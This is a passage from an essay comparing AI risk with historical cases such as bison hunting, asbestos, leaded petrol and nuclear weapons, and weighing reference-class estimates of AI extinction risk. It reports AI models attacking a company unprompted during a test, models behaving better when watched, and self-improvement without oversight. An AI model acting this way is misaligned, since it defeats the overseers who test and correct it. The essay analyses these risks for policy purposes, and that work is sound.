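**Producers.** Makrehchi finds that personal computers, the internet and smartphones all spread widely among users while a few companies controlled production, and thinks AI is following the same pattern. Having so few producers should make a limit easier to enforce, because inspectors could visit a few companies more easily than anyone could have followed thousands of hunters across the Plains.

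However, a small number of producers can use their position to influence research on their products, as General Motors and its partners did, and as a small group of asbestos companies did. The number of AI developers may also grow. Models spread easily once a developer publishes their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Kapoor and Narayanan say the models anyone can download are only months behind the best.

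**Limits on supply.** Each bison that hunters shot made the next one harder to find, and this eventually ended the hunt. AI has no close equivalent. Training a model on a book doesn't use up the book, so rivals can train on it too. If chips or electricity run short, prices rise and other companies build more factories and power stations, whereas hunters could not increase the supply of bison. Developers may run out of new human writing to train on, but they can also use text written by models. Makrehchi treats computing power, energy and data as real limits for now and says that AI would be much less predictable without them.

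A shortage of chips would slow AI whether or not AI was doing harm, much as cheap oil slowed drilling in 2015. Unlike bison hunting, AI has no natural stopping point that would force a halt. But that limit saved almost no bison, and governments restricted leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs by law although they had no natural limit either.

If AI killed everyone, the people who built it would die too. That gives them a reason to be careful that Columbus Delano, the secretary of the interior, never had, since he lost nothing when the bison disappeared. But it may not be enough. Suppose that releasing a model carried a one in 1,000 chance of human extinction and would make the company's owner enormously rich. The owner might accept that risk to their own life, as people do when they take dangerous jobs for high pay, but the expected toll for everyone else would be about eight million deaths. In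 smaller incidents, such as the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, the harm falls on outsiders, as it did with fracking.

**Speed.** Personal computers took nearly two decades to reach about 10% of the world's population, and the internet took about 25 years to reach half. Generative AI had hundreds of millions of users within one or two years, according to Makrehchi. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that trying a chatbot is very different from depending on one, which they expect to take decades.

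How fast a technology spreads matters mainly relative to how quickly its harm shows. Asbestos spread slowly, but the diseases took so long to appear that millions of people had breathed the dust before doctors understood the danger. A hacked computer system may be discovered within days or months, so developers can learn from it even if AI spreads fast. If relying on AI weakens children's ability to reason, it may take a decade to be sure, and by then schools might have rebuilt their teaching around AI.

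**Reversing the damage.** A company can switch off a model on its own servers far more easily than a city can remove asbestos from its schools. But the company cannot get back weights that it has published or that a thief has copied. Most of the earlier harms eventually led to laws, though late. A loss of human control might be permanent, which would leave no chance for a late response.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that earlier technologies amplified the power of people and institutions, while some AI systems now exercise power themselves. This claim is about what the systems do and does not imply that they are conscious. Some of the paper's examples are weak. A bank that lets a model decide on loans, for instance, has chosen to use it and can stop. The Hugging Face break-in is a better example, because OpenAI's models attacked the company without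 anyone telling them to.

A capable AI model might behave better while it is being watched, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own account of the risk. This is probably the most important difference between AI and the earlier cases. Inspectors who measured lead in the air did not have this problem. The difference makes AI more dangerous, but it also makes the historical record less informative, because none of the earlier remedies had to work against something that could evade them. The danger also has little to do with human recklessness, since careful and honest people could still lose control of such a system.

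AI developers are describing possible catastrophes before any has happened, which weakens the claim that people cannot see harm coming. These warnings do little to weaken the rest of the argument for distrust, because governments were slow to act on warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol.

### The nuclear comparison and its rivals

Nuclear weapons are among the most popular comparisons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. The works cover the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and safety rules within a country.

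Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with thousands of uses, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but finds three uses for the comparison that do not require the two technologies to be very alike. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, it shows what to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable because serious people once made similar ones. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* draws a related distinction between analogies that predict and those that only supply concepts.

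The main cautionary example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one reviewed work concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Likewise, countries that are behind in AI will probably refuse an agreement that keeps them behind.

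Even a warning from history applies to AI only if whatever caused the earlier failure has a close parallel. The Baruch Plan is a useful warning because China could have the same reason as the Soviet Union to reject an American plan. Proposals to track AI chips as inspectors track uranium require more similarities because they apply a past solution, not just a warning. Chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones, but they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. A thief who copied a trained model would also avoid many of the controls on chips. Some researchers in the review still think inspections could work if they concentrated on hardware.

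All these lessons come from a single history that nobody can rerun. If the Cold War had gone slightly differently, the same policies might now look foolish. Hatz also notes that early works compared AI with the 1940s, while newer ones compared it with the treaties of later decades, and suggests the best comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

Nuclear weapons are one of many analogies for AI. Matthijs Maas collected 55 in the Institute for Law & AI's 2023 survey *AI is Like…*, and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. They include a brain, an alien, a slave, a nuclear weapon, electricity and a pollutant. The choice of analogy can affect policy. Early debates about nanotechnology, for example, drew heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms.

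Maas also cites evidence that the effect is limited. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than those who read about it as a "virus," but most people in both groups recommended it. Metaphors for AI also change quickly. Making Science Public (2025), a blog, listed the common ones in August 2024, including the oracle and the digital assistant, and found barely a year later that they had shifted.

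The comparison lawmakers choose can determine when they act. If they treat AI as a product, the natural time to check it is when a company puts it on sale. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call the habit of fitting AI into older legal categories the "analogy trap," and argue that product-style rules take effect after developers have made the important design choices. Such rules would also have missed the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test.

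### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone considers similar enough to a new case to predict it. Suppose a life insurer wants to predict whether a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die within the year. He belongs to three groups, smokers, runners and people of 60, and each dies at a different rate. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* distinguishes a single forecast like this from repeated forecasts about many individuals. An insurer with a million customers can check which groupings gave the best predictions, but nobody can do that for the arrival of AI that surpasses people.

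The broadest comparison is between AI and technology in general. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) that two centuries of technological progress without mass unemployment or social collapse should reassure people about AI. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that AI's risk is essentially like that of any powerful technology.

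Technology includes spectacles, ploughs, computer viruses and nerve gas, which have almost nothing in common except that people made them using knowledge of the world. Someone who likes technology in general may dismiss worries about AI because earlier worriers looked foolish, and someone who dislikes it may distrust AI for the same reason they distrust smartphones, but neither attitude is evidence about AI. Even an enthusiast has to make exceptions, since governments have banned chemical weapons with little loss to anyone. A broad class offers many more examples than a narrow one, and "new technology usually helps" may be a reasonable starting point for somebody who knows nothing else, but people know a good deal more than that about AI.

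Narrower classes produce very different estimates. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses several of them to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction by 2070. The table gives some of the figures for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new, much more capable species | Share of other species that die out because of it | 0–67% | 6.7% |
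| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Asteroids, engineered diseases and similar threats | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The estimated chance of extinction ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how one combines the classes. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%.

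The figures for past inventions show how little the record can settle. No invention has caused human extinction, but an estimate of zero would be absurd after so few trials. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard statistical method that begins as if there had already been one trial and half an extinction. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated risk from the next one is

0.5/(n + 1)

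With seven threatening inventions this gives about 6%, and with 81 it gives 0.6%. The estimate changes tenfold depending on whether one counts broad categories, such as nuclear technology, or every invention within them. Another common method starts as if there had already been two trials and one extinction. It gives 1/(n + 2), which for the same historical record is about 11% with seven inventions and 1.2% with 81.

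Consumer products and weapons are also imperfect comparisons for AI. Product recalls show how often companies sell things with serious faults, but faults such as bad car brakes are a poor guide to the risk of human extinction. Although weapons may seem more alarming, the record of restraint is better for them than for consumer products, since states have abandoned most of their nuclear weapons programmes. But few companies intend their AI models only as weapons, and giving up AI, unlike giving up a bomb, would also mean giving up its uses in medicine and office software.

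Industrial revolutions resemble AI in changing many kinds of work at once, but there have been very few of them. Makrehchi adds other upheavals, including the Black Death and the exchange of crops, animals and diseases that followed Columbus, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed them all. That is true only of the societies that survived, and many peoples of the Americas did not survive contact with Europeans.

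The most frightening class of cases is the arrival of a more capable species. The bison case is usually told as an example of human recklessness, but in this class humanity is in the bison's position. The case then shows what can happen to a species when a more capable one exploits it. People killed bison for their hides, and the species survived only because a few people decided to keep some. But people evolved to compete for food and land, while developers train AI models and can change them. Whether AI belongs in this class depends on whether it will pursue its own aims and whether anyone could stop it, which are the questions the comparison was supposed to answer.

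Critics call the resulting exchange "reference class tennis," in which each side keeps answering the other with its own favourite class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. *Multitudinous outside views* predicts that a dozen AI researchers would produce at least a dozen classes, and recommends consulting many of them. This is sensible advice for avoiding overconfidence, but averaging several poor comparisons still gives a poor estimate, and the weights in this average are partly intuitive.

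*The Outside View isn't magic* recommends looking for a causal model with enough variables and data to make a reference class unnecessary. This advice agrees with Hesse's rule. For example, Gordon's model of the fishery predicts overfishing from costs and access, without relying on a comparison with pastures. Nobody has a comparable model of how superhuman AI would behave.

### What the cases can still supply

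An analogy can justify investigating a possibility without showing how likely it is. We can't estimate from the asbestos letters how likely it is that an AI company is hiding something, but the letters are reason enough to protect employees who speak out and to let outsiders see internal test results.

The cases also suggest some warning signs: sellers who pay for most of the safety research, follow-up studies that nobody funds, official reassurances without measurements to support them, and limits that no official is willing to enforce. Anyone can check for these in AI, and a government could correct most of them without first settling how dangerous AI is.

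Makrehchi proposes five tests for whether AI is leaving the pattern of earlier technologies. The signs would be that:

- simple trends no longer predict how well new models perform;
- AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight;
- harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it;
- computing power, energy and data no longer hold progress back;
- change overwhelms schools, courts and labour markets within months.

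The test for self-improvement is the most urgent, since METR already considers it plausible that Anthropic's models have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. The test for harm is harder to apply, because a rise in reported incidents may only mean that companies are reporting more. With all five tests, by the time the signs are clear, it may be too late to change course easily, which is the problem Collingridge described.

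Some remedies from the earlier cases should work for AI because the conditions that made them effective also exist there. An AI treaty could adapt the Montreal Protocol's measures by restricting trade in chips and helping poorer countries obtain them. Nuclear regulators require operators to show in advance that risks stay below a set level, and some works in Hatz's review propose the same for AI. Others recommend that developers agree beforehand on which events they must report, so that nobody has to decide whether to report during an embarrassing incident.

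The review also covers nuclear liability law, which makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident and often requires insurance. A similar rule could make AI companies more careful to prevent harms such as hospital hacks and data theft. It would do much less to prevent human extinction, because no one would survive to make a claim.
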